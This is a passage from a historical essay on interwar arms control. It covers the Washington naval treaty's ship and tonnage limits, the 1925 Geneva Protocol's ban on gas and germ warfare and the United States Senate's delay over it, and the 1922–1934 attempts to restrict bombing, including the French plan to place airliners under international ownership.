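The treaty lists by name every capital ship that each party could keep and sets ceilings for the fleets that would gradually replace them (full text in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships kept at first | 18 | 22 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
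| Ceiling for replacement capital ships (tons) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Ceiling for aircraft carriers (tons) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

Writers usually give the ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, as Nedved (2023) does. The treaty states only tonnages, and dividing them gives France and Italy 1.67. The 1.75 figure fits Hughes's original ceilings, which gave the United States and Britain 500,000 tons each.

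No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The parties could not begin building any before 12 November 1931, ten years after Hughes's speech. The exceptions were the two British ships and a small allowance for France and Italy from 1927, which neither country used during the ten years. After that, a navy could replace a ship once it was twenty years old. In *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, his report as New Zealand's delegate, Salmond (1922) calculated from the schedule that by 1942 Britain and the United States would have fifteen capital ships each and Japan nine.

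The treaty also restricted the rebuilding of old ships, since a navy could otherwise have built a new battleship around an old keel. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each ship. Britain, Japan and the United States could not change the side armour or the size and number of the main guns, except to finish work already begun on one British ship.

#### Carriers

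The carrier limits were the most forward-looking part of the treaty, since no navy had yet fought a battle with carriers. Hughes had proposed ceilings of 80,000 tons for the United States and Britain and 48,000 for Japan. The final ceilings were nearly 70 per cent higher, far above the carrier tonnage any navy had. The treaty also classed existing carriers as experimental, so the parties could replace them at any time.

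Each carrier could displace up to 27,000 tons and carry no gun above 8 inches. Within that limit, the treaty also capped the number of larger guns, which stopped a navy from adding a flight deck to a battleship and calling it a carrier. But each party could also build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and could use the hulls of capital ships it would otherwise have to scrap. The United States converted the battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*. A rule meant to save money by reusing condemned hulls gave both navies large carriers at a time when few admirals would have asked for new ones of that size.

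The two American carriers could not be kept within 33,000 tons. According to Naval Gazing, the navy claimed the extra 3,000 tons that the treaty allowed for protection, and recorded the 36,000-ton ships as 33,000 tons with a qualification. The clause allowing the extra tonnage mentions carriers, but it concerns rebuilding existing ships, and these two were still under construction.

The definition also excluded carriers of 10,000 tons or less, so they did not count towards the total.

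#### Cruisers and submarines

The treaty limited any other warship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit their number. Britain had wanted to abolish submarines. Salmond records the British argument that Germany had kept only nine or ten submarines at a time near the British coast, and that Britain had needed some 3,000 vessels to deal with them. France led the opposition, and the proposal failed. Britain then refused any limit on the number of ships it might use against submarines, including cruisers. It also thought it needed about seventy cruisers to police its empire, far more than the Americans or Japanese wanted it to have.

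The size limit suited Britain because its *Hawkins* class, the most powerful cruisers then in service, already came close to it. The limit was well above the size of an ordinary cruiser in 1921, and navies soon began building cruisers up to it. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers. It did not limit aircraft either, because Hughes had argued in his plan that navies could too easily adapt commercial types.

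#### Bases and exports

Article XIX required the United States, Britain and Japan to keep their fortifications and naval bases in listed Pacific territories as they were. They could replace worn-out equipment but not add coastal guns or enlarge repair yards. The list covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong, Formosa and several Japanese island groups. It left out Hawaii, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and the Japanese home islands.

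Several articles barred ways of evading the limits. A party could not sell or give a warship to a foreign navy, or build an oversized one in its yards for a country outside the treaty. If it went to war, it could not seize a warship it was building for another country. In peacetime, it could strengthen the decks of merchant ships to take guns of up to 6 inches, but could make no other preparations to arm them.

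### A common ton

A limit of 35,000 tons meant little until the parties agreed how to measure a ship's displacement. Displacement is the weight of the water a ship pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship and everything aboard, so it rises by thousands of tons when the ship takes on fuel. In 1921, each navy had its own convention for how full the tanks and magazines should be when displacement was measured.

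The Americans objected to the obvious solution, which was to count some fixed share of a full load, because their ships had to cross the Pacific. Suppose that a 35,000-ton limit had included fuel, and that an American battleship needed 6,000 tons of it while an Italian ship in the Mediterranean needed 2,000. The same limit would have left American designers 29,000 tons for hull, engines, armour and guns, and Italian designers 33,000.

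The negotiators therefore invented standard displacement, the weight of the complete ship with its crew, ammunition, food and stores aboard, but "without fuel or reserve feed water" (spare fresh water for the boilers). Naval Gazing notes that no ship ever put to sea in that condition. The measure removed most of the American disadvantage, but not all of it, because a ship that carries more fuel needs a larger hull to hold it. The treaty also specified a ton of 2,240 pounds, because some navies used the slightly lighter metric ton.

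Existing ships kept the tonnage their own navies had given them, so the tonnages of the 1922 fleets were never quite comparable. For new ships, the definition gave designers a reason to save weight on everything that counted, as the German tonnage limit did for the *Deutschland*, and to classify what they could as fuel or boiler water, which did not count.

### Declarations, review and withdrawal

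The treaty relied on governments' own declarations for verification. Before replacing a capital ship or carrier, a government had to tell the others the old ship's name and the date it authorised the new one. It also had to report when work began and finished, and the new ship's standard displacement, length, width and draft (its depth in the water). The treaty gave no one the right to check these figures by inspecting the ships. Hughes had also wanted to ban the making of guns, engines or hull sections before a government authorised the ship, which would have stopped a navy from stockpiling parts so it could start building suddenly. The final treaty contains no such ban.

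The rules on scrapping were stricter. The treaty entered into force on 17 August 1923. Within six months of that date, the owner of a condemned ship had to remove or destroy its guns, ammunition, fire-control equipment and radio, along with either its armour or its engines. Within eighteen months, the owner had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it permanently into a target, so no navy could quietly bring it back into service.

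The negotiators expected technology to change. Article XXI required the United States to arrange a conference after eight years to consider what changes to the treaty "possible technical and scientific developments" might require. Any party could also call a conference earlier if it thought new circumstances had affected its security. Either conference needed general agreement to change the treaty. A party at war could suspend most of its obligations if it judged that the war affected its naval defence.

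The treaty ran until the end of 1936 and would then continue until a party ended it. A party that wanted to leave had to give two years' notice, and its departure ended the treaty for all five. The notice period gave the others time to order ships of their own, but not to finish a battleship before the limits lapsed. Ending the treaty for everyone made sense for a balance among rivals, because Britain and the United States would not have kept to limits that Japan had abandoned. It also allowed the least satisfied member to end the whole treaty, as Japan later did.

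### The ships that were never built

The unfinished ships on Hughes's American and Japanese lists averaged about 41,000 tons, and the four British ones 43,000. The limit of 35,000 tons cut the size of the next generation of capital ships by 15 per cent or more when only one of them, *Hood*, was in service. Of the fifteen unfinished American ships, only two entered service as battleships and two more as carriers. Japan's eight-eight plan had called for sixteen ships. *Nagato* and *Mutsu* entered service as battleships and *Akagi* and *Kaga* as carriers, but the other twelve never did. Britain cancelled all four of its new battlecruisers.

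During the ten-year building holiday, Britain was the only one of the five powers to begin any capital ships, and it began only the two that the treaty allowed. Krepon calls the holiday a fiction because navies turned to heavy cruisers and submarines instead, but that is too strong for capital ships. Japan did especially well for the size of its economy. Naval Gazing puts its output at 18 per cent of America's, and an open race would hardly have left it with 60 per cent of America's tonnage.

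Some of the reduction would have happened without the treaty. Britain lacked the money and sailors to keep all its old battleships in service, and much of what it scrapped had little fighting value left. The American and Japanese programmes are better evidence that the treaty mattered. Yards in both countries had already laid down large ships, and each government would have found it hard to stop while the other kept building.

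Each party could see whether the others were complying with the main limits. A capital ship was about 700 feet long and took years to build in one of a few large yards, and legislatures had to approve the money. The treaty named the ships that each navy could keep, so any naval attaché or reporter could compare the list with the ships in harbour. The Allies had never had such an inventory in Germany. According to the Naval Institute's history, the navies scrapped their ships over the next five years precisely as the treaty directed.

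Weight was much harder to check. An observer could estimate a ship's length and beam from photographs, but its draft depended on how much it was carrying. On a hull 700 feet long and 100 feet wide, one extra foot of draft represents roughly 1,400 tons. Naval Gazing estimates that a government could have hidden an excess of perhaps 30 per cent by reporting a false draft before the cheating became obvious. Although a navy could not hide an extra battleship, it could therefore build a ship several thousand tons over the limit with some hope of concealing the excess.

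## The ban on gas and germ warfare, 1921–1930

The Washington conference that limited battleships also considered poison gas. A subcommittee of experts from the five naval powers advised in January 1922 that armies should remain free to use gas against one another. The delegates overruled the experts and adopted a ban, which never came into force. Three years later a conference in Geneva reused the ban's wording in the Geneva Protocol, which forbids gas and germ weapons in war and is still in force.

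### The experts' advice at Washington

The experts agreed "more or less unanimously" on the main points of the subcommittee's memorandum, which Zanders reprints. They argued that gas was so effective against an unprepared army that no nation would dare rely on an agreement an unscrupulous enemy might break. Many high explosives also gave off gases that affected men in the same way, so after the first battle of a war each side would find men who seemed to have been gassed, and either could use the doubt as an excuse for a full gas attack. No one, they said, could supervise the research that might discover new gases. Several existing war gases had large peacetime uses, so most of the experts thought it impracticable even to limit the quantities that factories made. They proposed protecting only cities and other large groups of non-combatants.

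The five American, British and French members knew gas from the war and insisted that it was much like shrapnel or the bayonet. The Japanese and Italian members, who knew it less well, were more doubtful that an army could keep it away from civilians.

Most of these reasons were weak grounds for rejecting a ban on use. Research and civilian manufacture could not be controlled, which would defeat a limit on possession, but a ban on use doesn't require controlling them. The danger of a surprise attack was a reason to keep masks and stocks of gas, and a ban on use allows both. The risk of confusing gas with explosives was a more direct objection, but it could matter only in small or doubtful incidents, because a gas bombardment on the scale of 1918 would be hard to mistake.

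The American delegation also had an advisory committee, which President Harding had chosen to represent prominent organisations and link the conference with the public. The committee wanted gas "abolished among nations, as abhorrent to civilization" and classed with poisoning wells and spreading disease. Hughes read its report to the other delegations and asked Elihu Root, a former secretary of war and of state, to draft a resolution. Root cited Article 171 of the Treaty of Versailles, which had banned gas in Germany. The other powers accepted his text the next day with minor changes, and it became Article V of a separate treaty on submarines and gas, signed on 6 February 1922.

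The gas article set no penalty for violations. When Root presented the treaty, he conceded that governments under the stress of war break even solemn promises, but he argued that "the public opinion of the world can punish" a nation that broke a simple rule based on common humanity.

### A treaty lost over submarines

The rest of the treaty tried to make submarines follow the rules for stopping merchant ships, and to end their use against merchant shipping altogether. France signed the treaty but never ratified it because it objected to the submarine clauses. All five signatories had to ratify the treaty for it to take effect, so the gas article never came into force.

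Zanders explains that submarines and gas shared a treaty because, after months of talks, they were the only new kinds of warfare on which the delegates had managed to agree restrictions. As a result, France's objection to the submarine provisions also blocked the gas ban. France had no comparable objection to the gas article, and in 1926 it ratified almost the same wording in a treaty that did not cover submarines.

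Five Central American states put a similar gas clause into a regional arms treaty, which took effect in November 1924. The League's Assembly wanted its members to join the Washington treaty, but the United States could not invite them until France ratified it. Colombia suggested that the League write its own convention. Norway's delegate objected that people could abolish war but could not make it humane.

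### The League asks the scientists

In 1920 the League's military advisers had already called gas cruel, but no more so than several other methods of war as long as armies used it only on combatants. Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician who then represented South Africa in the Assembly, wanted the League to ask scientists everywhere to publish their discoveries about poison gas. He thought a weapon everyone understood would be less useful and so less likely to be used in war. The League's committee on intellectual cooperation replied that it knew of no way to persuade scientists to do this.

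Cecil then won support for a report that would describe what future chemical weapons might do, but not how to make them. A small committee wrote to eight chemists and five bacteriologists, and four of each replied. In its report, finished in 1924, the committee said that the gases used in the First World War were in everyday industrial use. The chemists thought it possible, but unlikely, that anyone would find poisons that attacked the body in new ways. Nerve gases, developed before the Second World War, proved them wrong. The committee also warned that nobody had worked out how to protect civilians, and that a hostile country with a large chemical industry could prepare an attack in secret.

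The bacteriologists were more doubtful about germ weapons. They struggled to see a military use for typhus, cholera or plague, because an army could not confine an epidemic or stop it when the war ended. Germs would lose their potency if they dried on metal, and might not survive being fired in a shell. The experts took only one method seriously, dropping glass globes full of germs from an aeroplane. They disagreed about whether germs could destroy a country's crops or livestock. The committee concluded that germ weapons could not yet cripple an enemy's defences, but that further research might make them formidable.

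The League never officially released the report. Its Council said it trusted governments to publicise the findings, and Zanders knows of none that did.

### From an export ban to a use ban

On 4 May 1925 delegates met in Geneva to write a convention on the arms trade to replace the failed one of 1919. The League had worked hard to get the United States to attend. On 7 May the head of the American delegation, Congressman Theodore Burton, proposed a ban on exporting poisonous gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". Burton pointed out that someone would have to separate war gases from industrial ones, and that countries that made gas would keep a weapon that others could no longer buy.

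The lawyers first had to consider whether gas was already illegal, because the draft convention let governments license arms exports only if international law allowed the weapons' use. The legal committee could not agree. Hungary's delegate pointed to the Versailles treaty, but Poland's legal adviser considered the Washington text more of a moral condemnation than settled law. On 20 May Eduardo Cobián of Spain, which was then using gas against Berber rebels in Morocco, reported four competing options to the conference.

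The military committee then tried to define what the ban would cover. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) describes the meeting as the diplomats' first encounter with the dual-use problem. The Italian general Alberto de Marinis read out the opinions the League had collected from scientists. André Mayer of the Collège de France had written that most of the substances were common materials and were made in much the same way as medicines. Joaquin Zanetti of Columbia University had warned that a chemical works could switch to war gases "almost overnight". The French delegate, Colonel Édouard Réquin, thought a treaty could at most ban the export of certain shells already filled with gas.

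On 23 May the Americans narrowed their proposal to gases "exclusively designed or intended" for war. This would have protected ordinary commerce but removed most of the ban's effect. Chlorine bought for a bleach works could later fill gas cylinders, and nobody could call it exclusively military when it crossed the border.

States without a chemical industry objected to the American plan even if it worked, because they could not buy gas to retaliate with, while a neighbour with chemical plants could still make it and might use it. Colonel Mehmed Tevfik of Turkey argued that if some countries prepared for gas warfare, others would have to import gas to defend themselves. Brazil and Greece also wanted equal treatment for producers and non-producers. Hungary, whose peace treaty barred it from having gas, asked the conference to at least exempt gas masks and other protective equipment. It also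 wanted every country to publish its discoveries about defence against gas. Critics answered that rules on defence would imply that gas warfare might happen, and Hungary withdrew the proposal.

De Marinis concluded that a trade ban was worthless unless states first promised not to use gas. The delegates had no instructions to make such a promise, so the military committee recommended a special conference. Poland had first suggested raising the matter at a planned conference on arms manufacture, but Britain and Italy preferred a separate meeting. De Marinis thought the Soviet Union, which had refused to attend the current conference, might be persuaded to come to a separate one.

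On 5 June Switzerland's Colonel Lohner complained that the conference was about to put off the question when it could act at once. Burton agreed, and said the more than forty states represented could adopt the gas article from Washington. If they would not, he said, President Coolidge was ready to call a conference of his own. Nearly every speaker supported the idea. France and Norway still thought the League should prevent wars instead of regulating them, but neither tried to stop the others.

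The delegates approved the one-page text on 10 June and signed it on 17 June. Of forty-four delegations, twenty-six had authority to sign that day. A ban on use was easier to agree on than a ban on exports, though it had looked far more ambitious a month earlier, because it required nothing of customs officers or chemical firms and its terms were the same for countries with and without factories.

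### How germ weapons came in

General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, the head of the Polish delegation, asked on 7 May that any decision about gas also cover germs, but later drafts repeatedly omitted them. On 8 June he protested that a country could make germ weapons cheaply and in complete secrecy, but could not confine the disease to enemy soldiers once it released them. Nobody objected to adding germs, and Burton accepted the amendment immediately, although his instructions did not mention them. He called such warfare "so revolting and so foul" that all civilised nations must condemn it.

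The ban on germ warfare was the part of the Protocol that most clearly covered a weapon before armies had it. Armies had gas officers, factories and doctrine to protect, but no working germ weapon, and the League's own experts doubted that one was practical. Governments could therefore renounce germ warfare without losing anything they had, which probably explains why the amendment passed in a single sitting.

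Zanders looked for Poland's motives and found that much of the archive is gone. Between 1916 and 1923 the country had more than 400,000 cases of typhus and over 140,000 deaths. Sosnkowski's ten-year-old daughter died in the influenza epidemic of 1918. In the summer of 1924 Polish newspapers repeated a British report that the Soviets were developing a "bacillus bomb". The historian Andrzej Krajewski suggests that Polish intelligence on Soviet experiments persuaded the Americans, but Zanders could not establish what the intelligence contained. Another historian, Christopher Blackburn, claims that the Bolsheviks deliberately spread typhus during their war with Poland, but Zanders found that the sources behind this claim do not support it.

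Zanders prefers a broader explanation. Poland shared a border of about 1,500 kilometres with the Soviet Union, which stood outside both the League and the conference, and Poland feared that the Soviets might one day have weapons they had never promised not to use. Although the treaty could not restrain a state that had not joined it, parties owed the promise only to one another, so signing left Poland free to use such weapons against the Soviets. Poland could also hope that they would join later, which they did in 1928.

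### What the text forbids and allows

The parties to the Protocol accept a ban on the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous ...". They extend the ban to "bacteriological methods of warfare" and agree "to be bound as between themselves". The Protocol covers gas however an army delivers it, whereas the Hague declaration of 1899 covered only projectiles.

The preamble adds that most powers had already banned gas by treaty. The legal committee had been less confident of this three weeks earlier.

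The Protocol leaves parties free to research, make, store and sell gas and germ weapons, and to train troops with them. It has no inspections or penalties, and it created no body to investigate alleged attacks. It applies only to use "in war" and only between parties. As Zanders points out, a state could therefore use gas against a colony or an insurgent group without breaking the Protocol. The Protocol would not have covered Spain's gas attacks in Morocco, which continued until 1927, even if Spain had already ratified it.

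The words "or other gases" caused the longest dispute over the Protocol's text. Britain said in 1930 that they included tear gas. In the 1960s the United States, which was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, said the Protocol covered neither. The United Nations General Assembly voted 80 to 3 in 1969 that international law forbade the use of any chemical agent in war, but 36 countries abstained, including Britain and France.

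### Reservations and ratifications

France ratified the Geneva Protocol in May 1926 with two reservations. The ban would bind France only towards other parties to the protocol, and it would no longer apply towards any enemy whose forces or allies did not observe it. Many other countries copied these reservations.

| State | Year it became a party | Conditions on retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1926 | Free to reply with gas or germs |
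| Italy | 1928 | None stated |
| Soviet Union | 1928 | Same as France |
| Germany | 1929 | None stated |
| Britain | 1930 | Same as France |
| Netherlands | 1930 | Free to reply with gas, but never with germs |
| United States | 1975 | Same as the Netherlands |

The reservation about allies allowed more than retaliation against the state that had used gas. If two allied states were at war with France and one of them used gas, France would be free to use gas against both, including the one that had kept its promise.

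For states with these reservations, the Protocol amounted to a no-first-use promise. Zanders argues that it was close to one even without reservations, because it works like a contract, and a party that breaks a contract cannot hold the others to it. On this reading, Germany, which attached no conditions, could also have answered a gas attack with gas. The later treaties that ban possession of these weapons rule out such retaliation, because each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to have them.

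The Protocol took general effect on 8 February 1928, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *1925 Geneva Protocol*. But it bound each state only once that state had ratified it, and only towards others that had also ratified. Japan and the United States had still not done so when the decade ended.

### Why the American Senate held back

In March 1922, seven weeks after the signing of the Washington treaty, the Senate had approved it by 72 votes to none. Its wording on gas was nearly the same as the Protocol's. The Senate did not begin debating the Protocol until December 1926, eighteen months after Burton signed it, and opponents used the delay to their advantage.

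The army's Chemical Warfare Service had been struggling to survive since the war ended. In 1925 its magazine, the Chemical Warfare Bulletin, repeated the Washington subcommittee's arguments, including the claim that fumes from explosives would make it impossible to know who had used gas. The American Chemical Society, many of whose members had served in the wartime corps, lobbied every senator, and veterans' organisations sent petitions. The Harvard biologist Meselson writes in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* that opponents formed a National Association for Chemical Defense solely to prevent ratification. Supporters had no comparable organisation.

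The debate opened with a letter from General John Pershing, who had commanded the American army in France. He warned that research might produce a gas that killed instantly, and that permitting gas in any form could lead to the poisoning of whole populations. Senator James Wadsworth, who chaired the military affairs committee, replied that gas had been "the least cruel of any in the last war, as the figures prove".

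The figures did seem to help Wadsworth's case. Britain officially counted 180,983 gassed soldiers, of whom 6,062 died, or about 3.3 per cent. Other weapons killed a far larger share of the men they hit. But documents released much later showed that official counts omitted whole categories of gas casualties. The soldiers counted also had masks and training for much of the war, so their death rate was a poor guide to what gas would do to a city full of people without masks, which was what Pershing feared. According to Meselson, the Protocol's supporters seemed unprepared to make these arguments. They mostly assured the Senate, correctly, that the text still allowed the United States to prepare to fight with gas if an enemy used it first, which gave senators little reason to be enthusiastic about the Protocol.

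The administration could not find a two-thirds majority, and the Protocol went back to committee without a vote. President Truman withdrew it in 1947 as obsolete. In 1952 the American diplomat Benjamin Cohen blamed the failure on isolationism and distrust of anything from Geneva. These attitudes may have lost the Protocol some votes, but the Senate had kept the country out of the League before it approved the 1922 treaty, so hostility to the League cannot explain the change by itself. A newer factor was the organised lobby, which had eighteen months to work.

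President Nixon (1970), in *Message to the Senate Transmitting the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, asked the Senate again to approve the Protocol. The foreign relations committee supported it but would not accept the administration's view that it did not cover tear gas and herbicides, and approval stalled for four years. President Ford's administration resolved the dispute in 1974 by keeping that interpretation but promising, as a matter of policy, not to use either first in war except in narrow cases, such as controlling rioting prisoners or rescuing a pilot. The Senate approved the Protocol unanimously that December, and Ford ratified it in January 1975.

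### Defining a weapon by its purpose

After 1925, League committees kept studying the dual-use problem to prepare for a general disarmament conference. Their solution, now called the general purpose criterion, appeared in an early form in a draft treaty that Britain presented in 1933. Under this criterion, any poisonous chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and amount that fit that purpose. A waterworks may therefore store tonnes of chlorine to purify water, but the same chlorine is a weapon if an army stores it for a gas attack.

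A list of forbidden substances would have disrupted ordinary industry if it included chlorine. It would also have missed any gas not yet discovered, so a government could have escaped the ban by inventing a new one. Captain Crozier had objected similarly in 1899 to describing a forbidden bullet by its construction.

Burton's export proposals had already used the word "intended", so defining weapons by their purpose was not entirely new in 1933. This worked badly in an export rule because a customs officer can examine a cargo but not a foreign buyer's plans. There was also no agreed ban on use to settle which purposes were forbidden. The criterion is easier to apply in a ban on possession, because inspectors can compare the amount a plant makes with the amount its customers need. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 both define weapons by purpose.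 The chemical treaty also lists the most worrying substances to guide inspectors, but its ban is not limited to them. The biological treaty has no inspectorate, so judging a laboratory's purpose under it is much harder.

### Was the Protocol empty?

A government could ratify the Protocol and build a large stock of gas without breaking any rule, and many governments prepared for gas warfare. Arms Control Law states that the share of independent countries with an active offensive programme was highest on the eve of the Second World War. Critics are right that the Protocol gave the victim of a gas attack no help beyond permission to retaliate.

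The Protocol's defenders can reply that it set a clear line. It forbade all use of poison gas in war between its parties, whatever the amount or target. The Washington experts would have allowed gas against troops but not against cities. Armies would then have had to decide how close to a town they could use a weapon that drifts on the wind. The head of the League's military commission had admitted in 1920 that gas "could not be regulated and limited to any well defined area". Under the Protocol, the first gas shell was a violation, and both sides would know it. The reservations depended on this, because a threat to retaliate works best when an enemy knows exactly what will trigger it. The main exception to this clarity was tear gas, because governments disagreed about whether the ban covered it.

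Zanders also argues that the Protocol made it harder for governments to justify spending on weapons they had promised not to use first. This is hard to reconcile with the spread of gas programmes in the 1930s. It is also hard to reconcile with the Washington experts' fear of an unprepared army, since a no-first-use promise gives a cautious general staff a reason to keep some gas in reserve. The argument is more persuasive for the decades after 1945, when the Protocol's ban on use became the starting point for the two treaties that banned possession.

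## Attempts to restrict bombing, 1922–1934

The Washington conference agreed to restrict battleships and poison gas but gave up on limiting aircraft. Its subcommittee of air experts reported that governments had no practical way to limit the number or characteristics of military or commercial aircraft, except airships. Any country's civil aviation could serve as a military reserve, as Germany's did, and nobody wanted to hold back civil aviation when it was only a few years old. The experts suggested adapting the laws of war to aircraft instead. The conference therefore asked a commission of jurists to write rules for the use of aircraft, rather than limiting their possession.

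### The Hague air rules of 1923

The Commission of Jurists met at The Hague from December 1922 to February 1923 under the American lawyer John Bassett Moore. Its members came from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. Despite its title, the commission's *Hague Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy* (1923) also contains a full code for air warfare.

Article 22 forbids bombing "for the purpose of terrorizing the civil population", of injuring non-combatants or of destroying private property of no military character. Article 24 allows an airman to attack only military objectives, meaning targets whose destruction would give an obvious military advantage, and only if they are on a short list: armed forces, military works and depots, important and well-known arms factories, and transport lines in military use.

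The rules depend on how close the target is to the land fighting. Away from the front, airmen may not bomb towns as such. If they cannot hit an arms factory without indiscriminately bombing the people around it, they must not attack it. Near the front, a commander may bomb a town if the troops gathered there are important enough to justify the danger to its inhabitants. A state that breaks these rules owes compensation.

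The Japanese and Dutch delegates had wanted to ban all bombing of towns away from the front, while soldiers had wanted much more freedom to bomb. The American army's draft, sent to the State Department in November 1922 (*The Acting Secretary of War (Wainwright) to the Secretary of State*), would have allowed attacks on steel mills, gas works, power stations and parliament buildings. It would also have let airmen bomb enemy supply routes up to a hundred miles behind the lines and punish a town that refused to hand over supplies. The jurists left the mills, power stations and parliaments off their list of permitted targets, and Article 23 forbids bombing to extort money or goods.

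The rules had two weaknesses. Under Article 22, the legality of a bombing depended on the attacker's purpose, so a crew that destroyed a district of houses could say it had been aiming at the factory in the middle. The jurists also left their main terms undefined. A 1934 article from the U.S. Naval Institute questioned the meaning of "immediate neighborhood" and "indiscriminate," and criticized the rules for treating aircraft more strictly than guns. The rules for naval guns gave a battleship more freedom to shell a port than the air rules gave its seaplane to bomb the same port.

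No state ratified the code. In April 1927 a member of parliament asked the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, to propose stricter rules for air warfare, and Baldwin answered that doing so would complicate the disarmament talks already under way (Hansard (1927)). Three years later the government said that the powers had been unable to agree on the draft (Hansard (1930)). Hanke (1993), in *The 1923 Hague Rules of Air Warfare*, collects other explanations, from malice to the belief that lawyers should prevent war instead of regulating it. The American draft suggests a simpler reason, that the jurists had written a narrower rule than air staffs would accept.

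British airmen later changed their minds. Hanke cites a note of 7 July 1932 in which the Air Ministry advocated adopting the Hague rules. By then other governments were proposing to abolish bombing, and a rule that allowed attacks on military objectives would at least let the Royal Air Force (RAF) keep its bombers.

### The French plan

Those proposals came from the World Disarmament Conference, which the League opened in Geneva on 2 February 1932. Sixty-one states took part, according to Scovill's (1972) thesis *The Royal Air Force, the Middle East, and Disarmament, 1919-1934*, which is based on British Cabinet and Air Ministry papers. The first session began an hour late because the League's Council was discussing the fighting between Japan and China at Shanghai.

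Many people in Britain expected the next war to open with what contemporaries called a knock-out blow. As *World police for world peace* (2009) describes it, hundreds or thousands of bombers would attack London without warning, break the population's morale and force the government to surrender within days or weeks. Delegations therefore gave bombing unusual attention. By the end of March, the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, counted six states, including Germany, that wanted to abolish military aviation, ten that wanted limits on bombers or their equipment, and eight, including the United States, that wanted rules to protect civilians.

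The French war minister, André Tardieu, had published the most elaborate plan on 5 February, before the general debate began. Only the League would be allowed to use heavy bombers. It would also control all large civil aircraft and command an international force to aid states under attack. A state whose territory had been bombed could respond with its whole air force, including aircraft set aside for the League, as long as it notified the League. The plan also made arbitration compulsory. Hardly any states supported it except Poland, Belgium and France's allies in the Little Entente (Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia).

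The idea of an international air force also had supporters outside France. Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism* (2021) describes it as part of serious British and American proposals for world peace from the 1920s to the 1940s. The related book, *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, links its appeal to the use of aircraft in the colonies. Aircraft seemed to control vast territories there at little cost, so internationalists thought they could enforce international law in the same way.

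French motives were more doubtful. A. C. Temperley, a British general at the conference, later wrote that the men who devised the Tardieu plan "did not mean to disarm at all", and *France and the World Disarmament Conference* finds support for this in the French Foreign Ministry's archives. But France also had a real reason to ask for guarantees first, because it had fewer people and less industry than Germany, and its larger armed forces were its main protection.

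The Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany no air force. German delegates wanted equality, and argued that the other powers should either disarm to Germany's level or let Germany rearm to theirs. Abolishing all military aviation would have given Germany equality in the air without requiring it to give up any legal aircraft. France would have lost more than a thousand aircraft, while Germany would have kept its airliners and aircraft industry.

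Britain might have resolved the disagreement by promising to defend France. Simon told the Cabinet that France would not support any agreement without more security, but he advised against new obligations because neither the British public nor the Dominions (the self-governing countries of the empire) would accept them. The ministers agreed with him in April.

### Airliners as bombers

The French delegation explained in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) that arming a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. If a treaty limited only air forces, each government would have to watch its neighbours' airlines.

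The Junkers G 24, a German three-engined airliner with seats for nine passengers, shows how small the change from airliner to bomber could be. In the mid-1920s, while a factory in Sweden was fitting these aircraft with new engines, Chile, the Soviet Union and Spain took an interest in a military version, which became the K 30 bomber. A website on the history of Junkers lists the K 30 with a crew of four, a take-off weight of 6,780 kilograms and a top speed of 180 kilometres an hour. Nine passengers and their luggage weigh about 800 kilograms, so an aircraft with guns, bomb racks and a gunner in place of the passengers and their seats could probably still lift about half a tonne of bombs.

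Lord Londonderry, the British air minister, made a similar calculation for whole fleets. In a Cabinet memorandum of April 1932, which Scovill found in the archives, he imagined that Britain and France had both given up their bombers.

| Aircraft left without bombers | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Other military aircraft | 150 | 1,021 |
| Civil aircraft | 35 | 269 |
| Total | 185 | 1,290 |

Londonderry said these French aircraft could still drop 210 tons of bombs on London in a day. If all 1,290 took part, each would drop an average of about 165 kilograms, a third of what a converted G 24 might carry. At the same average load, the 269 civil aircraft alone could have dropped about 44 tons. In June a Cabinet sub-committee on air-raid precautions estimated that 100 tons of bombs would cause 5,000 casualties in London, or 50 per ton. At that rate, the French civil fleet could have caused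 about 2,200 casualties a day.

Londonderry's total looks too high. The sub-committee expected 100 tons to fall on London on the first day of a war with France, presumably with French bombers taking part. Londonderry's total was more than twice that, even though it assumed that France had scrapped its bombers. He may have estimated the most that France could drop, while the sub-committee estimated what it probably would drop, but the Air Ministry also had a reason to make abolition look dangerous.

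The danger did not depend on his exact figures, however, because stricter limits on military aircraft made airliners more valuable as a reserve. A few slow, unarmoured airliners would matter little in a war between ordinary air forces, because fighters could shoot them down, but they would matter much more if a treaty had abolished fighters and bombers. A Cabinet committee had concluded in January that abolition would give supremacy in the air to the country with the largest civil fleet, and it was certain that this would not be Britain.

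France proposed to solve this by having International Air Transport Unions own every transport aircraft above a certain empty weight, a figure the memorandum left blank. The Unions would plan the routes, choose the aircraft and license the pilots, and international companies would run the services with crews from all the member states. The League could requisition the aircraft at any time, and governments would promise never to do so themselves. The French delegation admitted that a weight limit alone might not stop small national aircraft from being useful in war, and suggested limiting engine power as well.

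A practical weakness of the scheme was that governments would still own the airfields, so on any given night some of the League's airliners would be on German, French or British soil. In a crisis, only the promise would stop a government from seizing them. The Unions would probably have made secret preparation harder, since bomb racks would be difficult to hide from a foreign crew, but they could not have ruled out a sudden seizure.

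Governments had other objections. Canada, which relied on aircraft to cover great distances, told the British government that internationalisation was not feasible. British air leaders feared that France would dominate the new bodies. Londonderry argued that countries with growing airlines, including the United States, would refuse to hold back their growth. The trade in parts was just as hard to control. Time magazine reported that Britain sold 80 aircraft engines to Germany as commercial goods, and replied curtly when the French embassy suggested that the engines could power bombers.

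### Police bombing

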